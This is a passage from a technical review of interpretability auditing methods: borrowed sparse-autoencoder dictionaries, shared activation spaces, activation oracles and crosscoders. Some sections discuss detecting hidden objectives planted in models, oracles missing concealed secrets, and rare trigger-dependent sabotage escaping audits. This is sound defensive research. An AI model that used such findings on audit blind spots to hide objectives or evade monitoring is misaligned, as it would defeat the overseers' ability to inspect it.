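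### Attaching a model to the frozen dictionary

To attach a fifth model, Ognev and colleagues freeze the dictionary and train only the new model's encoder, decoder and offsets. For each stretch of text, the reference models vote on which features are active, and the new model learns to reconstruct its own activation from those features. In half the training steps, the new model selects the features instead.

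They tested this by leaving out each of the four models in turn, training a dictionary on the other three, and then attaching the fourth. On their own, the attached models reached 97–98% of the explained variance of dedicated dictionaries that had the same short training. Compared with the fully trained dictionaries in the table above, they reached about 94–96%, which is still high.

The researchers also compared each attached model with a version of SharedSAE that had included it from the start. When the reference models selected the features, attachment explained 97.9–99.7% as much variance as inclusion from the start. Leaving these four models out of the reference set therefore reduced reconstruction quality only slightly. However, all four are small base models, and the test text was English web text of the kind used to train the dictionary.

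Qwen3.5-2B is less like the reference models because three of every four of its layers replace ordinary attention (the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier tokens) with linear attention, a variant that needs less compute. Ognev and colleagues attached it twice, once with the steps in which the new model selects features alone and once without them. When the reference models selected the features, both versions matched a dictionary trained with Qwen3.5 included. When Qwen3.5 selected them alone, the version attached with those steps reached 97% of dedicated quality, and the version attached without them reached only 43%.

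An auditor who checked the attachment while the reference models were still running would have approved both versions. One change to the training procedure closed nearly the whole gap, so the unfamiliar architecture was evidently not an obstacle in itself.

Two other attachments worked equally well. For Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a post-trained version of one of the reference models, the attachment explained 1.006 times as much variance as the model's dedicated dictionary. For Hunyuan 1.8B, a Tencent model with no relative in the reference set, the ratio was 1.010.

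### Three routes into the same dictionary

Other researchers attach new models with less training. Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, use a single labelled dictionary, built for Google's Gemma 2 2B, as the reference for models from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. They run 500,000 texts through both models and record how strongly each feature responds to each text at its peak. Then they solve

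```
minimize  ‖ A_target − A_reference Tᵀ ‖²    subject to  T Tᵀ = I
```

where the rows of the two A matrices are texts and the columns are the target's units (single neurons or coordinates) and the reference features. The constraint allows T to rotate or reflect the space but not to stretch it. Taking the peak response avoids the tokenizer problem, at the price of discarding where in the text the response occurred.

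To find a concept in the target, an auditor picks the matching Gemma feature and ranks the target's units by their similarity to it. The ranking always has a top unit, even if the target lacks the concept. For the Gemma feature labelled as dreams and vivid experiences, the top unit in one Llama model responded to a passage about a hallucination brought on by tiredness, and the top unit in another responded to a passage about someone falling asleep on a plane. Puri and colleagues reasonably count these as related, but a report that called both units "dreams" would contain a small misattribution. An auditor also can't search for a concept that has no entry in Gemma's dictionary.

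Wu and Che train their dictionary on four reference models and give the target only a decoder:

```
z(x)  =  encoder( h₁(x), …, h₄(x) )      from the reference models only
ĥ(x)  =  D z(x)                          prediction of the target's activation
r(x)  =  h(x) − ĥ(x)                     what the prediction misses
```

The target does not affect which features are active. If a "deception" feature is active in z on some prompt, the reference models responded to the prompt that way, and D only shows how well such responses predict the target's activations. Wu and Che therefore count an active feature as evidence about the target only if the target's decoder also gives it weight, if it lines up with a difference in behaviour, or if intervening on it has an effect.

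Ognev and colleagues tested all three methods on the same frozen SharedSAE dictionary, and implemented the other two methods themselves. The figures are explained variance as a share of what a dedicated dictionary explains.

| Route | Who selects the features | Held-out Gemma | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own encoder and decoder | The target | 98% | 97% |
| Decoder only | The reference models | 80% | 88% |
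| Linear alignment | One reference model's encoder, after translation | 69% | 67% |

Linear alignment here translated everything into Qwen3's activations, using a more flexible mapping than the rotation of Puri and colleagues, which did worse. The comparison comes from the developers of the winning method, but it holds the dictionary and the reference set constant, so the attachment alone can produce a gap of almost 30 percentage points.

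The most direct evidence on changing the reference set comes from Wu and Che, who trained one dictionary on Llama, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen2.5, and another on Llama, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral. The share of Qwen2.5's variance left unexplained was 0.53 when the reference set included it and 0.73 when it did not. For Mistral, the corresponding shares were 0.35 and 0.59. Wu and Che attribute the increase for Qwen2.5 to its exclusion from the reference set.

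However, excluding Qwen2.5 removes both its influence on which features the dictionary learns and its activations from the encoder's input, so the features must be inferred from other models' activations on the same text. The 80% for Gemma in the table shows that leaving a model's activations out of the encoder's input can make results much worse even with a good dictionary. Some of the increase from 0.53 to 0.73 therefore probably comes from attaching only a decoder, though nobody has measured how much.

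Wu and Che treat the unexplained part r as a source of findings and train a second, smaller dictionary on it. They planted three hidden objectives in Mistral and Qwen2.5, including one to promote a fictional dessert brand. In this dictionary, the feature that best separated transcripts with the objective from ordinary ones was related to the objective in every run. On Mistral, the best objective-related feature ranked 12th on average in a dictionary trained on the target and 9th in a crosscoder.

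The comparison somewhat favours the second dictionary, because it was trained on a few hundred transcripts, many of which displayed the objective, while the other two methods were trained on 400 million tokens. Still, it shows how an auditor can use a reference set without treating it as complete.

### Similar contexts, different effects

Even if the attachment works, a ready-made description only records which texts activate a feature and may be wrong about what the feature does.

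To test the descriptions, Ognev and colleagues took 90 shared features and had a separate label written for each model, using only that model's strongest examples. All four labels named the same concept for 88 of the features. This is an upper estimate, because the features were selected for broad and consistent use. In a more varied sample of 100 features, only about 11% of the descriptions were clear enough to pass the researchers' threshold in a given model. Dedicated dictionaries did no better (4–10%), so the low rate is due more to the difficulty of automatic labelling than to sharing features across models.

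Scores for how well a description matches a feature's activations correlated at about 0.92 between models, but scores for whether intervening on the feature produces the described behaviour correlated at only 0.37.

A direct test of the features' effects gave similar results. The researchers steered each model with each feature, listed the 30 tokens whose probability scores rose most, and compared the lists between models. The median overlap was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched features. The overlap understates the agreement, since a geology feature promoted English terms in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen3. But steering with some features, such as those for month names, never produced the concept in any of the models, no matter how reliably those features detected it.

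A borrowed label is thus decent evidence that a feature of the target responds to threats, for example, but poor evidence that the feature makes the target threaten anyone. An auditor has to steer the target itself to support the second claim.

### A shared space without a dictionary

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) describes a Universal Activation Bus, which translates every model's activations into one space of 3,072 dimensions. Any tool built in that space should then work for every connected model. The reference models are Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Falcon3 3B, and the activations come from the middle layer.

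```
normalize   u = W_m (h − μ_m) / σ_m
encode      z = Φ_in( A_m u )
decode      û = B_m Φ_out( z ),  then undo the normalization
```

Subtracting the mean μ and dividing by the standard deviation σ puts all the coordinates on one scale. The matrix W then whitens the activations by removing the correlations between coordinates, so that the activations vary about equally in every direction. This prevents a model with a few very large directions from dominating, much as equal votes do in SharedSAE. Each model has its own linear adapters, A and B, and all models share the small networks Φ_in and Φ_out.

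Training rewards three things: recovering each model's activation after a round trip, recovering one model's activation from another's, and placing the same text close together in the shared space whichever model read it. Kim and colleagues then freeze everything. A new model learns only its two adapters, with the loss

```
c(x)  =  average of z_m(x) over the reference models
loss  =  round-trip error + ‖ z_new(x) − c(x) ‖²
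```

The second term of this formula pulls the new model towards the average of the reference models on every training text, so the result depends directly on which models are in the reference set. If three reference models represent a text in one way and a fourth in another, the average lies three quarters of the way from the fourth model's representation to the majority's. Adding a second model like the fourth would move the average towards the fourth. The term also counts real differences between the new model and the reference models as error to be reduced. The round-trip term works against this, because it rewards the adapters for keeping whatever they need to rebuild the new model's activation.

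#### Which models got in

Kim and colleagues screened candidate models before connecting them. They fitted a linear map between each candidate and Llama 3.2 3B, then used the map to pick out the matching text from 4,096 possibilities. They kept only the candidates for which this worked more than half the time. The exact threshold hardly mattered, because every score was either at least 90% or at most 5%.

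Five of the nine candidates failed: Phi-3.5-mini (1.7%), Gemma 3 4B (1.0%), Mistral 7B (2.6%), Yi 1.5 6B (4.7%) and Apertus 8B (0.1%). The good results that follow therefore come from models that already resembled Llama. Using Qwen as the reference produced the same split, but Qwen is in the group that matches Llama. Using Mistral or Gemma would be more informative, because it would test whether the rejected models match one another.

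A model that fails this screen may still be readable by other means. Wu and Che attached a version of Mistral 7B to their dictionary, and a smaller Gemma 3 is one of SharedSAE's four models. Passing is also a weaker guarantee than the scores suggest, because the linear maps for the four candidates that passed explained only 34–44% of the variance in the activations they predicted. Recognising which text a model has read takes much less information than reproducing how the model represents it.

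#### What OLMo lost

In the main test, Kim and colleagues attached OLMo 2 7B after freezing the bus. Its activations led to the right text more than 99% of the time, but its round trip through the bus explained only 73% of the variance. The round trip explained at least 97% for each of the four reference models when the researchers left that model out and attached it in the same way.

They suggest that OLMo's activations, with 4,096 numbers each, are too wide for a space of 3,072 dimensions. A calculation supports this. After whitening, activations vary about equally in all 4,096 directions, and a linear decoder with 3,072 inputs can cover at most 3,072 of them. The best possible score is therefore about 3,072/4,096, or 0.75, and OLMo scored 0.734. For Qwen2.5 7B, which has 3,584 numbers per activation, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.86, and the model scored 0.83.

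Having a close relative among the reference models didn't help either. Llama 3.1 8B has one and still scored only 0.735, while the larger Falcon3 10B scored 0.965. So OLMo's low score mostly reflects a width that suited the reference models, and is very weak evidence about whether OLMo has features they lack.

The 0.75 limit also weakens an otherwise useful experiment. Kim and colleagues built the bus from two, three and four reference models and attached OLMo each time. Explained variance rose from 0.712 to 0.723 and then 0.734. That looks like a small benefit from a more varied reference set, but the limit left little room for a larger one. They also tried only one combination of models for each number of reference models.

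### Reusing probes and text interpreters

Auditors want the bus for its tools, and an average score for those tools can hide a serious weakness. Kim and colleagues trained one probe for each of nine properties on the four reference models together, then applied the probes unchanged to OLMo. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). The average AUROC was 0.966 on the reference models and 0.959 on OLMo.

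The probe for bias scored 0.853 on OLMo and 0.956–0.988 on the reference models, which means it ranked about 15% of pairs wrongly on OLMo and 1–4% on the others. The average across tasks barely changed because several of the other tasks are very easy. For example, the toxicity task contrasts hostile comments with news articles, which a probe could tell apart by style alone, and all five models scored at least 0.999. On refusals and sentiment, OLMo did slightly better than any reference model.

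The name "bias" is also too broad for the data. The examples are questions about social groups, and the probe distinguishes ambiguous questions from those that give enough information to answer them. Kim and colleagues fitted separate probes only to the reference models, so we can't tell whether the translation lost this distinction or OLMo represents it less clearly to begin with.

The researchers also trained a sparse autoencoder in the shared space. Its reconstruction left 11% of the variance unexplained for OLMo and 13–15% for the reference models. OLMo's lower figure doesn't show that it fits best, because it describes OLMo's activations after translation, when the adapter has already pulled them towards the reference average and discarded what didn't fit. When the researchers put the reconstructions back into the models, OLMo's next-token loss rose the most, by 0.40 compared with 0.19–0.35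 for the others. With a dedicated dictionary for OLMo, the increase was only 0.13. An auditor who measures reconstruction quality in a shared space should repeat the measurement in the target's own activations.

The third tool was a version of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' text interpreter trained for Qwen2.5 7B. The bus translated other models' activations into Qwen2.5's coordinates so that the interpreter could describe them. To check the descriptions, Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from each description which of the nine test sets the original text came from. The classifier was right 95.3% of the time for descriptions of Qwen2.5's own activations, 88–94% for the four reference models and 84.9% for OLMo.

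Almost all of OLMo's shortfall came from the sentiment texts. The classifier recognised three of the 50 (6%), compared with 86–100% of each of the other eight kinds. The probe for sentiment had worked well on OLMo, so the information had reached the shared space and was lost later, either in the translation to Qwen2.5 or in the description. The usual quality score, which compares the rebuilt activation with the original, did not reflect this loss, as OLMo scored highest of all the translated models.

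In another experiment, Kim and colleagues translated an activation from one model into a second model's coordinates and let the second model's upper layers predict the next token. The result matched the second model's own prediction in 72–88% of cases. It matched the first model's prediction about as often as the two models agree without any intervention. When a combination of Llama's activation and Qwen's upper layers was asked which AI model it was, the output named Qwen.

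Only the last position came from the first model, and the second model processed the rest of the text as usual, so the second model's influence was bound to be large. Still, the result is consistent with the suspicion that these translations preserve what a text is about better than what is peculiar to the model that processed it.

### Interpreters that answer questions

Other interpreters, such as activation oracles, answer an auditor's questions about an activation. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) makes such an interpreter portable by splitting it into an adapter and a language model. The adapter turns the target's activation into a series of vectors that the language model can process like words, and the language model then answers questions about them. The adapter first learns to make the language model reproduce the text that the target was processing. Both parts then train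 on questions such as what someone's profession was or what the text is about.

To move a reader to a new target model, the researchers freeze the language model and train a new adapter. They tested this by training a reader to answer questions from Llama 3.1 8B and then giving it an adapter for Qwen3 4B. Its answers were about as close to the correct ones as those of a reader trained on Qwen3 from the start (0.347 and 0.344 on a standard similarity score). An activation oracle scored 0.234 on the same test.

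On this evidence, changing the reference model did not make the results worse. But the questions are all about the input text, which every language model has to represent, and the activations in this comparison come from layer 0, where a model has done little more than take in the text. Auditors more often want to know what the target has concluded or is concealing, and the adapter can't be trained on questions about that unless someone already knows the answers.

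Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested activation oracles on concealed information. Each oracle is a copy of a language model with extra training, and it receives a second model's activations at reserved positions in its prompt. The target models were versions of Qwen3 8B that play a guessing game. Each version has a secret word (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) and gives hints without saying it.

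Bersia and Gaintseva kept the oracles' training texts and procedure the same and changed only the model that supplied the activations. That model was either the ordinary Qwen3, a version with a different secret from the target's, or a version with the same secret. The third oracle had the closest match to the target and might have been expected to read it best. These are the results for targets trained on nothing but the game:

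| Source of the oracle's training activations | Named the exact word |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen3 | 94% |
| Version with a different secret | 71% |
| Version with the same secret | 35% |

The blind spot depended on which version of the model the oracle was trained on. When one target had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on the leaf version gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the moon oracle did the reverse. A probe on the oracle's internal activations could still identify the secret far more often than chance, so the information had reached the oracle in each case. The probability of the right word recovered most when the researchers removed the extra training from a group of the oracle's middle layers (18 to 23).

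A plausible reason is that the oracle learned to ignore the secret because it was present in every activation during training and never helped answer a question. If so, an oracle trained on a model would also tend to fail to report a hidden objective that influences everything the model does.

The first two rows of the table come close to an experiment that research on reference sets mostly lacks. In both, the target was new to the oracle, only the reference model differed, and the test was whether the oracle found something known to be there. Changing the reference model raised the omission rate from 6% to 29%. The third row goes against the lesson from genetics that a closer match is better, at least for tools that learn what to report as well as how to read.

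The experiment used only five secret words and one model per reference set, and every model was a variant of Qwen3 8B. When the targets had learned to refuse all questions about the secret, every oracle did worse and the differences between the oracles were smaller.

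## What a borrowed dictionary leaves out or mislabels

The oracles in the guessing game left out a word even though they had received the information. A borrowed dictionary can leave out one of the target's features for a simpler reason, which is that it has no entry for it. Nobody seems to have removed a known feature from a reference set and tracked what happens to it in a new language model. But much of the answer follows from geometry, and experiments on images and synthetic data provide some of the rest.

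### Where the missing feature goes

Let t be a direction of length 1 that stands for the target's own feature, and let it fire at strength s. It splits into a part that the reference features can build between them and a part at right angles to all of them:

```
t = t_in + t_out
s · t_in     appears under the labels of reference features
s · t_out    falls into the reconstruction error
```

Suppose the dictionary has two features, r1 = (1, 0, 0) and r2 = (0, 1, 0), and the target's own feature is t = (0.6, 0, 0.8). When t fires alone at strength 2, the activation is (1.2, 0, 1.6). The encoder scores r1 at 1.2 and r2 at 0, so the audit reports r1 at strength 1.2 although r1 is inactive. The audit therefore misattributes t's activity to r1 and omits t.

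The error is (0, 0, 1.6), with a squared length of 2.56 out of 4, so on this token the dictionary loses 64% of the activation. Now let t fire on 1% of tokens, always when r1 is silent, and let the other features contribute a mean squared length of 4, which the dictionary reproduces perfectly:

```
mean squared error     0.01 × 2.56      = 0.0256
mean squared length    4 + 0.01 × 4     = 4.04
share lost             0.0256 / 4.04    ≈ 0.6%
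```

The figure for explained variance would be slightly different but still tiny. The dedicated dictionaries that Ognev and colleagues trained already left 13–19% of the variance unexplained, so another 0.6% would go unnoticed.

The loss also depends on how closely t resembles r1. The table keeps everything else in the example fixed and changes only their overlap (the cosine of the angle between them):

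| Overlap of t with r1 | Strength reported for r1 | Share of squared length lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6% |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 0.1% |

Reconstruction error is smallest for the features that a borrowed dictionary mislabels most strongly. An auditor who searches this error for missing features will therefore tend to find features unlike any in the reference set. For example, a feature for "my developers are testing me" could be so close to a reference feature for school exams that it leaves almost no error, and the auditor would report it as "exams".

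If r1 is already active at strength 3, the audit labels it correctly but reports its strength as 4.2. If the dictionary keeps only its few strongest features and r1's strength of 1.2 is too low to be included, r1 doesn't appear and all of t goes into the error.

Real dictionaries have many more features than dimensions, so their features can combine to form almost any direction, and t_out is nearly zero. They are limited instead by how many features can be active at once. How much of t a single unrelated feature can absorb depends on how crowded the space is. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) placed 16,384 nearly random directions in 768 dimensions, and the average overlap between a direction and its nearest neighbour was about 0.15. A neighbour that close absorbs only about 2% of a missing feature's squared length. A missing feature is therefore strongly misattributed to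 one label only if the reference dictionary contains a related feature. Otherwise, it mostly ends up in the error or spread thinly over many labels.

### Refitting can move a label

So far the reference directions have stayed fixed. Attaching a model usually involves refitting, which lets the target's decoder column for feature 1 move away from r1. If the target never uses r1, training can rotate that column until it aligns with t. Reconstruction is then perfect, and the audit reports t at its full strength of 2 under the label written for r1.

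If the target uses both, one column has to serve for both. Let them fire at the same strength but never together, on shares p₁ and p_t of the tokens. The column with the lowest squared error is then the leading eigenvector of

```
M = p₁ r1 r1ᵀ + p_t t tᵀ
```

The two directions, r1 and t, are 53° apart. If one fires ten times as often as the other, the column ends up about 3° from the more frequent one. When that is r1, the old label remains accurate for most of what it covers. The label is therefore most likely to become inaccurate where the target rarely uses the concept it describes. SharedSAE limits this drift by using the reference models to select the active features in half the training steps.

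*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) has a short proof that the fit alone cannot reveal such a change. Take a linear autoencoder whose decoder W has perpendicular columns of length 1, and rotate it by any orthogonal matrix Q:

```
W′ = WQ
W′W′ᵀ = W Q Qᵀ Wᵀ = WWᵀ
z′ = Qᵀ z
```

A rotation can change the feature scores z without changing any reconstruction. With a 45° rotation, an activation that had feature 1 at strength 3 now has feature 1 at 2.12 and feature 2 at −2.12. A probe that reads all the scores loses no information because it can undo the rotation, but a label on a single feature no longer describes the same thing. Sparse autoencoders have less freedom to rotate because most rotations would make more features active. The proof also doesn't show that refitting rotates anything in practice.

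*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) retrained a whole general-purpose dictionary on United Nations debates. The retrained dictionary had high explained variance on the debates but largely lost its fit to ordinary web text. Its feature directions must have changed, so the old labels may no longer fit them, but the researchers measured reconstruction and did not check the labels.

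### A fish missing from the training data

The closest measured case of a missing concept comes from an image model. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the model's activations for ten kinds of picture. They then repeated the training without one kind, the tench (a freshwater fish), and tested how well the features could still pick out tench pictures. They measured this with F1, which combines precision (the share of selected pictures that show a tench) and recall (the share of tench pictures that the features select).

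With tench in the training data, one feature of a TopK dictionary identified tench pictures with an F1 of 0.98. Without it, the best combination of features learned from the other nine classes reached 0.80. For a plain ReLU dictionary, F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.74. Its substitute features were usually right when they flagged a picture as tench (precision 0.94), but they missed 39% of the tench pictures (recall 0.61).

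An auditor would probably do much worse. Zhang and colleagues used labelled tench pictures to decide which features to combine, and someone who doesn't suspect that the concept exists can't do that. Tench was also the easiest of the ten classes to separate in the original activations. An auditor couldn't have noticed the gap from the other nine classes, since their error rates changed by about 0.01 at most. The experiment removed a concept from the training data and kept the model the same, so it supports the first half of the argument about reference sets, that a gap in the dictionary lowers recall, but doesn't test the half about transfer between models.

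To find where wrong labels come from, the same researchers also trained dictionaries on partly overlapping synthetic clusters, selected features for each cluster, and labelled those features with the cluster they fitted best. When the features that fired on all of one cluster also fired on all of another, the label was wrong in 80–83% of cases. In 70–74% of cases, the wrong label named the other cluster that those features covered most fully. The dictionaries had been trained on every cluster, so overlap alone is enough to get features labelled as a neighbouring cluster.

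### Good reconstruction with few true features

Even a dedicated dictionary can reconstruct activations well without containing the features that produced them. Testing this requires data whose true features are known, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each synthetic activation from about 20 of them. They gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and number of active features, and counted a true feature as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

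When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance. One of these, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, plain TopK, recovered 99.9% of them from the same data. The features were therefore recoverable, and the failures came from how the other designs enforce sparsity. BatchTopK, for example, fixes the average number of active features over a batch, while TopK fixes the number for every activation. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter rule makes training less likely to settle on a different set of directions that works nearly as well.

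Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a similar gap between reconstruction and feature recovery on synthetic data with correlated features and features nested inside broader ones. They compared five designs. Matching Pursuit, which selects features one at a time and subtracts each before choosing the next, had the highest explained variance but recovered the true features poorly. As they packed the true features more tightly, its reconstruction improved and its recovery got worse. Matryoshka recovered features best but reconstructed poorly. Someone who borrows the dictionary with the highest explained variance could therefore end up with the least meaningful labels.

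Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues tested how well dictionaries with random directions would do. On Gemma 2 2B, a fully trained JumpReLU dictionary explained 85% of the variance. One whose decoder directions were random and never trained explained 58%. A third, whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, explained 79%. The researchers also tested whether descriptions of a dictionary's features predicted which texts would activate them. A BatchTopK dictionary with the same restriction scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one and 0.5 for guessing.

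The last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the restricted dictionary still had plenty of room to learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to a random vector can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any feature perpendicular to that vector. The frozen dictionary's result is the more useful warning. If a new model reaches 58% with a borrowed dictionary, that score may not be evidence of shared features, which is one reason audits need recall tests with known answers.

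### Why rare behaviours are most exposed

Training gives a dictionary's limited entries to whatever reduces the error most. For a feature that fires on a share p of tokens at strength s and overlaps by c with the nearest existing entry, a new entry saves on average

```
saving per token = p · s² · (1 − c²)
```

Adding the missing feature t from the first example would reduce the average loss by 0.0256. Splitting a common feature into two finer ones might reduce the loss by only 0.15 each time it fires, but if it fires on 20% of tokens, the average reduction is 0.03, so the dictionary entry goes to the common feature instead of t. If t fired on one token in 10,000, its average reduction would be a hundred times smaller. The reduction is also proportional to the square of how strongly a feature fires, so a feature that is ten times rarer reduces the average loss equally if it fires about 3.2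 times as strongly.

The second synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues shows this effect. They varied how often features fired, from about one activation in 16 to about one in 300,000, and kept everything else the same. All four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK, which had found nearly all the features when they were equally common, recovered only 43% once most were rare, and the other designs recovered 7–9%. The recovered features were almost all the most frequent ones.

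The dictionary in that test had as many entries as there were true features. Dictionaries used in practice almost certainly have fewer, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 4,096 entries for 16,384 features. They note that when a dictionary is too narrow, mixing features in one entry lowers its error. A rare feature can then be a small component of an entry whose label describes something common.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives an example from bird photographs. The researchers looked for a feature that matched "purple underparts", but none of the four pictures it retrieved showed such a bird. They attributed this to the very small number of birds with purple underparts in the data. This is only one example, and they didn't add more of these birds to see whether a feature would appear.

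The behaviours that worry auditors most, such as sabotage that depends on a trigger phrase, are often rare by design. A larger reference set helps only if some of its models have the behaviour's feature. If none do, the feature never appears in the activations that the dictionary learns from (p = 0), and adding more text or entries won't produce it. Attaching the target model afterwards doesn't necessarily help, because the same arithmetic applies to the refitted columns.

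The old dictionary's reconstruction error can still contain what its entries lack. In the experiment on United Nations debates, features trained on this error resembled the dictionary's existing features less than those from other ways of adapting it. This is partly by construction, because the old dictionary had already removed what it could explain. Training on the error also has the problem from the first table, since a debate-specific feature that closely resembled an old one would have left little error to learn from.

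### How much dictionaries disagree anyway

Some gaps come from the random seed, which determines the numbers training starts from, rather than from the reference set. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same model and text, changing only the seed. They matched the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For Llama 3 8B, the two dictionaries shared 30% of their features.

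Many of the unshared features are interpretable. One dictionary for Pythia 160M, a small research model, had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted the feature's activity well. The closest feature in a second dictionary, trained from a different random seed, had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to single characters or short fragments inside longer words. An auditor who used the second dictionary would have missed the citation feature, even though that dictionary was also trained on Pythia 160M.

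Later work varied the amount of training text and the number of active features (k). Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries from three seeds at each of three values of k. Ghosh and colleagues used the same test for a shared feature as Paulo and Belrose. Lim and colleagues' test is easier to pass because it compares only decoder directions and lets several features have the same match.

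| Source | Model | What differs | Features shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Seed | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | Seed | 42% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 5 million tokens or 500 million | 2% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 50 million tokens or 500 million | 29% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, k = 64 | Seed (all three agree) | 64% |
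| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, k = 128 | Seed (all three agree) | 56% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, k = 256 | Seed (all three agree) | 3% |

The result in the last row is exaggerated because 69% of the features at k = 256 never fired. Among those that fired often enough to count, about 16% were stable. The experiment also used the same text order for every seed, which probably made the dictionaries more alike than fully independent ones would be.

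Reconstruction scores show almost none of this. Ghosh and colleagues' dictionaries trained on 50 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the 500-million-token version, with fewer than a third of the features in common. SharedSAE's explained variance differed by at most 0.003 between three seeds, which is likewise little evidence that the three dictionaries contain the same features.

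Ghosh and colleagues also give examples of how labels carry over between matched features. In one pair with a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6, the best match for a medical-topics feature was a feature for mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a cosine above 0.8, both features responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs. These cases are hand-picked, but they are a good reason not to copy a label from one feature to another merely because the two are the best match available.

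Rarity also matters. Paulo and Belrose found that features shared by all nine of their Pythia dictionaries tended to fire often, while those that appeared in only one tended to fire rarely. Lim and colleagues found that frequency was a weak predictor of stability. It ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 61% of the time, compared with 82% for crowding, the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. But they excluded features that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, so their result is weak evidence about the very rare features that matter most in an audit.

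#### Different features, or different ways of dividing the same space

Disagreement between seeds is less worrying if both dictionaries cover the same directions and only divide them up differently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found good evidence that this happens in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and found that most features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. These unstable features fired less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable features), and removing them damaged reconstruction far less than removing a quarter as many stable features. Yet the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space from one seed to the next.

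Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, reached a similar conclusion by trying to rebuild one seed's features from another's. Only 20% of the decoder directions could be rebuilt from a single counterpart. Li then compared the seeds' attribution graphs (maps of influence between features). Combinations of a few features reproduced 57% of another seed's graph, while one-to-one matching reproduced 22%. A count of one-to-one matches will therefore overstate how much information a dictionary lacks. The count is still a fair measure of whether labels carry over, since each label belongs to a single feature.

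Li's results also depend heavily on the cutoff for counting a feature as active. For the features active in one seed, combinations of all the other seed's features reproduced 85% of the graph, but combinations of only its active features reproduced 47%. Adding back the tenth of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the difference. Some apparent omissions in a borrowed dictionary will be suitable features that fall just below the cutoff and so are missing from the list the auditor reads.

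A mismatch between a borrowed dictionary and a dedicated one is weak evidence against the reference set until someone has compared two dedicated dictionaries. For example, 70% of the target's dedicated features might have no match in the borrowed dictionary. If a second dedicated dictionary trained with a new seed fails to match 58% of the target's dedicated features, as happened with Pythia 160M, only the remaining 12 percentage points hint at a problem with the reference models.

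Retraining the borrowed dictionary with different seeds can help separate the two causes. With nine seeds instead of two, the share of features that appeared in only one Pythia dictionary fell from 58% to about 35%. A feature missing by bad luck therefore has a fair chance of appearing under another seed, though it may take many runs, while a feature that none of the reference models has should stay missing after any number of runs.

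## How the choice of comparison model changes what looks distinctive

Programmers reviewing a new version of a program usually read only the lines that have changed. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the idea of auditing AI models this way to a team at OpenAI in 2018. Auditing only the differences could save much work, since a new model may have millions of features and share most of them with older ones.

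A feature is new only in comparison with some other model. If an auditor changes the comparison model, or even how the comparison tool enforces sparsity, the list of distinctive features can change although the target model is the same.

### Crosscoders and the relative decoder norm

A crosscoder reads two models' activations on the same text and describes both with one list of feature scores. Each feature has a separate direction in each model:

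```
f    = ReLU( E_A x_A + E_B x_B + c )
x̂_A  = D_A f + b_A
x̂_B  = D_B f + b_B
loss = ‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ Σ f_i ( ‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖ )
```

Here f_i is the score of feature i, and d_i^A and d_i^B are its directions in models A and B. The last term of the loss is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the number and strength of the active features and with the length of their directions. If a feature is useless for reconstructing model B, the penalty shrinks its direction there towards zero. The relative decoder norm compares the two lengths:

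```
R_i = ‖d_i^A‖ / ( ‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖ )
```

A value near 1 marks a feature as exclusive to A, a value near 0 marks it as exclusive to B, and a value near 0.5 means both models use it about equally. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The values fell into three clear clusters, with between four and five thousand features exclusive to each model. Most of the exclusive features were hard to interpret.

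### Why joint training favours shared features

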